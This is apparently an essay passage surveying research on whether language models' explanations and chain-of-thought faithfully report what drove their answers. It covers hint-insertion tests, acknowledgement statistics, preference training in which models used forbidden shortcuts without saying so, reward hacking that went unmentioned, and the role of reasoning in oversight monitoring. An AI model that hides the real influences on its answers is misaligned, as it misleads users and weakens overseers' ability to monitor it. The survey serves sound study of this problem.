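The results show that an acceptable explanation for an answer is almost no evidence that GPT-3 would have given that answer, but they don't prove that its explanations misreport its reasons. As Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, the model may have enough information about several options to explain any of them, just as a person can explain an answer they wouldn't have given. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that the usual ways of getting an answer out of a language model are imperfect, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacked the right one.

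### Testing whether a rationale mentions what mattered

To test whether a rationale is faithful, researchers change the input and observe the model's behaviour. For example, if the model gives the neck as its reason for answering "giraffe", they could paint over the neck in the image. If the model still answers "giraffe" with the same confidence, the neck probably wasn't its main reason.

Most tests on text add something instead. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model asked why Jordan did this might answer "to be helpful". Suppose someone inserts one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the answer becomes "to take credit". Since only that word changed, it must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should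 mention the secrecy.

It isn't enough to count how often the model mentions words that changed its answer, because a model could score perfectly by mentioning every inserted word. Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation between influence (whether the word changed the answer) and mention (whether the explanation cites it). For two yes-or-no quantities, this is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

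a = words that changed the answer and appear in the explanation

b = words that changed the answer but don't appear

c = words that didn't change the answer but do appear

d = words that neither changed the answer nor appear

Suppose 50 of 100 inserted words change the answer. If the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the other 50, φ is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500 = 0.6. A model that mentions every word gets no credit, because ad and bc are both zero.

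Turpin and colleagues popularised a related test in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues changed the answers that models gave at the time, but went unmentioned in the models' step-by-step reasoning.

Later studies applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

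Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in those runs acknowledged depending on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of them, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters, a measure of model size, explained almost none of this variation.

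Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges. The two methods often gave different results.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
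| Hidden data about the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With the professor hint, for example, a phrase search counts any reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion, while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning relied on it. If a model mentions the professor, works through the problem and then settles on the professor's answer, the phrase search would count its reasoning but Sonnet might not.

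Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, a changed version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes more generally that every faithfulness test is a proxy and that conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

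### When the hint goes unmentioned

Some researchers doubt that leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text must omit much of what happens inside a model, so an explanation can be incomplete without being false. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that checking only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint would have labelled at least 80% of it unfaithful.

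The reasoning that had failed then went through two other tests. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B, so the reasoning had often contributed to the answer. The other test makes the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning, then checks whether it still gives the same answer without writing any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step that affected the answer.

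Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. They adapted pass@k, the measure Yue and colleagues used, to estimate the chance that at least one of k samples that follow the hint also mentions it. With the professor hint, that chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the rise as a sign that the hint was often left out because the written reasoning was incomplete. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in data tags or visual marks.

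This result is less reassuring for users, who normally see one explanation, not 16. If every question had the same mention rate, a rate of only 13% per sample would produce the 90% figure. Zaman and Srivastava also found that unmentioned hints could influence the answer through the reasoning. In those cases, the reasoning helped produce the answer, but someone reading it wouldn't learn about the hint.

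### Explanations written after the answer

Most of these results concern reasoning written before an answer, but in Brack and Wiegreffe's studies, people approve rationales written after it. Cheah and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text correctly describes what drove the decision, from causal faithfulness, which is whether the decision depended on the text. A rationale written after the answer can't have caused it, so only explanatory faithfulness applies.

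Replacing such a rationale with dots would reveal nothing, because the model has already answered. Inserting a word or a hint still works, provided the model chooses its own answer. The unlearning test could also work, because it checks answers that the model gives without writing any reasoning. One could let MAGMA name the animal, ask it for a rationale, and then test whether covering the animal's neck changes its answer.

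The acknowledgement rates for reasoning models don't apply directly to short rationales, because a long reasoning text has room to discuss a hint, while a six-word rationale may have room for only one reason. Young's comparison between the reasoning and the final response is more relevant. By a rough keyword count, influential hints were mentioned in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final response only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

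Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but that may be too strong. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and, as Young describes it, didn't ask for an explanation, so a short response might mention nothing. Still, someone who reads only the final response will miss most of the influences that appear in the reasoning.

### Faithfulness before and after preference training

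*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) comes closest to measuring how approval affects faithfulness. The paper tests Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks with a forbidden shortcut. In one, the model solved maths problems with a "math book" in the prompt that could contain the solution, but was instructed not to use the solutions. In the other, it chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about a person with a named profession, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

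Ferreira and colleagues measured how much the model used the shortcut by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word like "person". They also counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the shortcut. The untrained model already tended to use the shortcut without acknowledging it. When it always took the most probable next word, having the solution raised its maths accuracy by 18.1 points but raised the rate of acknowledgement by only 1.6 points.

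Next, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on preference pairs picked the best. The table compares the reward model's picks with single responses.

| Measure | Single response | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Maths: accuracy gained from the solution | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Maths: reasoning that acknowledges the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
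| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: increase due to the profession | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Pronouns: reasoning that acknowledges the profession | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The pronoun results are more worrying than the maths results. The profession's effect on the answers grew by 13.3 points, but acknowledgement rose by only 7. The maths results are weaker evidence because accuracy rose more without the solution than with it, so the reward model seems mainly to have selected correct answers. Acknowledgement was also too rare in the maths results to fall much.

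Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model with DPO, pairing the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest out of ten. They compared models before and after training across the two tasks, two reward models and two ways of generating answers. In seven of the eight comparisons, the shortcut's effect on the answers grew, while acknowledgement of the shortcut grew by less or shrank.

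They attribute this to the reward model having access only to the text of a response. It gives high scores to correct answers and lower scores to responses that say they broke the instruction, so a response that uses the solution without saying so scores well and avoids the penalty. A human judge who saw only the text would have the same problem.

The experiment differs from preference feedback on rationales in that reward models did the judging, the reasoning came before the answer, and the instructions forbade a shortcut, which gave the model an incentive to hide its use. MAGMA had no forbidden shortcut, but a milder incentive to hide the real reason exists whenever that reason would look bad, as with the dry grass behind the giraffe. The effect of preference training may also depend on the setting, since Cheah and colleagues cite work by McMillan and colleagues in which training on human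 preferences improved faithfulness.

Ferreira and colleagues reduced misleading explanations in both tasks by telling the reward model whether the answer changes when the shortcut is removed. The equivalent for a rationale would be to show the judge "it has a long neck" with a note that the model still answered "giraffe" when the neck was covered.

### Training for faithfulness directly

Cheah and colleagues reward explanations without using a judge's opinion of them. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and compare the model's answers with and without the insertion. They reward the explanation if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way on e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations.

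The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and as high as 0.691 on datasets the models hadn't trained on. If half of all insertions influenced the answer and the model mentioned half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that mention and influence matched about 83% of the time. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict which insertions would change their answers. Those models learned to predict well but still didn't mention the influences in their explanations, so recognising an influence wasn't enough to make a model disclose it.

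This approach requires repeating the test during training, because whether a reason is faithful depends on the model that gives it and may change as that model trains. By contrast, anyone training another model can reuse a human's verdict that "it has a long neck" is a good reason for "giraffe". The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Training on random words taught Llama a little about disclosing users' opinions but didn't help Qwen, and training on opinions didn't help either model with random words. The reward depends only on whether the explanation handles one inserted phrase correctly, so the rest could still be invented.

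Better scores on a faithfulness test can also mislead. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train models on several such tests, then examined the reasoning whose scores had changed most. Some of it had become more concise or more consistent with the answer, but some had become a justification of an answer the model had already settled on, which the tests should detect.

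### The case for approved rationales and the case for leaving reasoning alone

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's actual reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists what people use explanations for, including learning something, checking whether the explainer understands, teaching the explainer and persuading others. If a model labels a picture "giraffe" and explains that "it has a long neck", someone who has never seen a giraffe can learn from the explanation and check it against the picture. This works even if the model relied on the grass in the picture, because the user is checking the answer rather than how the model reached it.

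Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations can help users in this way, but warn against treating the help as a sign of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights, because they would learn to trust the answers whose highlights looked better. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

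The risk is greatest when people can't check the answer themselves and have to rely on the reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's reasoning. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

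The objection is stronger for reasoning that overseers read to check for misbehaviour. Rewarding that reasoning for looking good can make it less informative, because the model may learn to leave out whatever a grader would penalise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning (its chain of thought) during reinforcement learning.

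Hiding the reasoning from graders removes one incentive to disguise it but doesn't make it faithful. By Young's account, Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that imperfect reasoning can still be very useful for monitoring, because it only has to reveal enough to catch bad behaviour.

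The two positions are compatible if the approved text and the monitored text are separate. People can judge the short rationale that users will read, while training does not reward the reasoning before the answer for how it looks. The separation may be incomplete, because the same model writes both texts and training on one could change the other.
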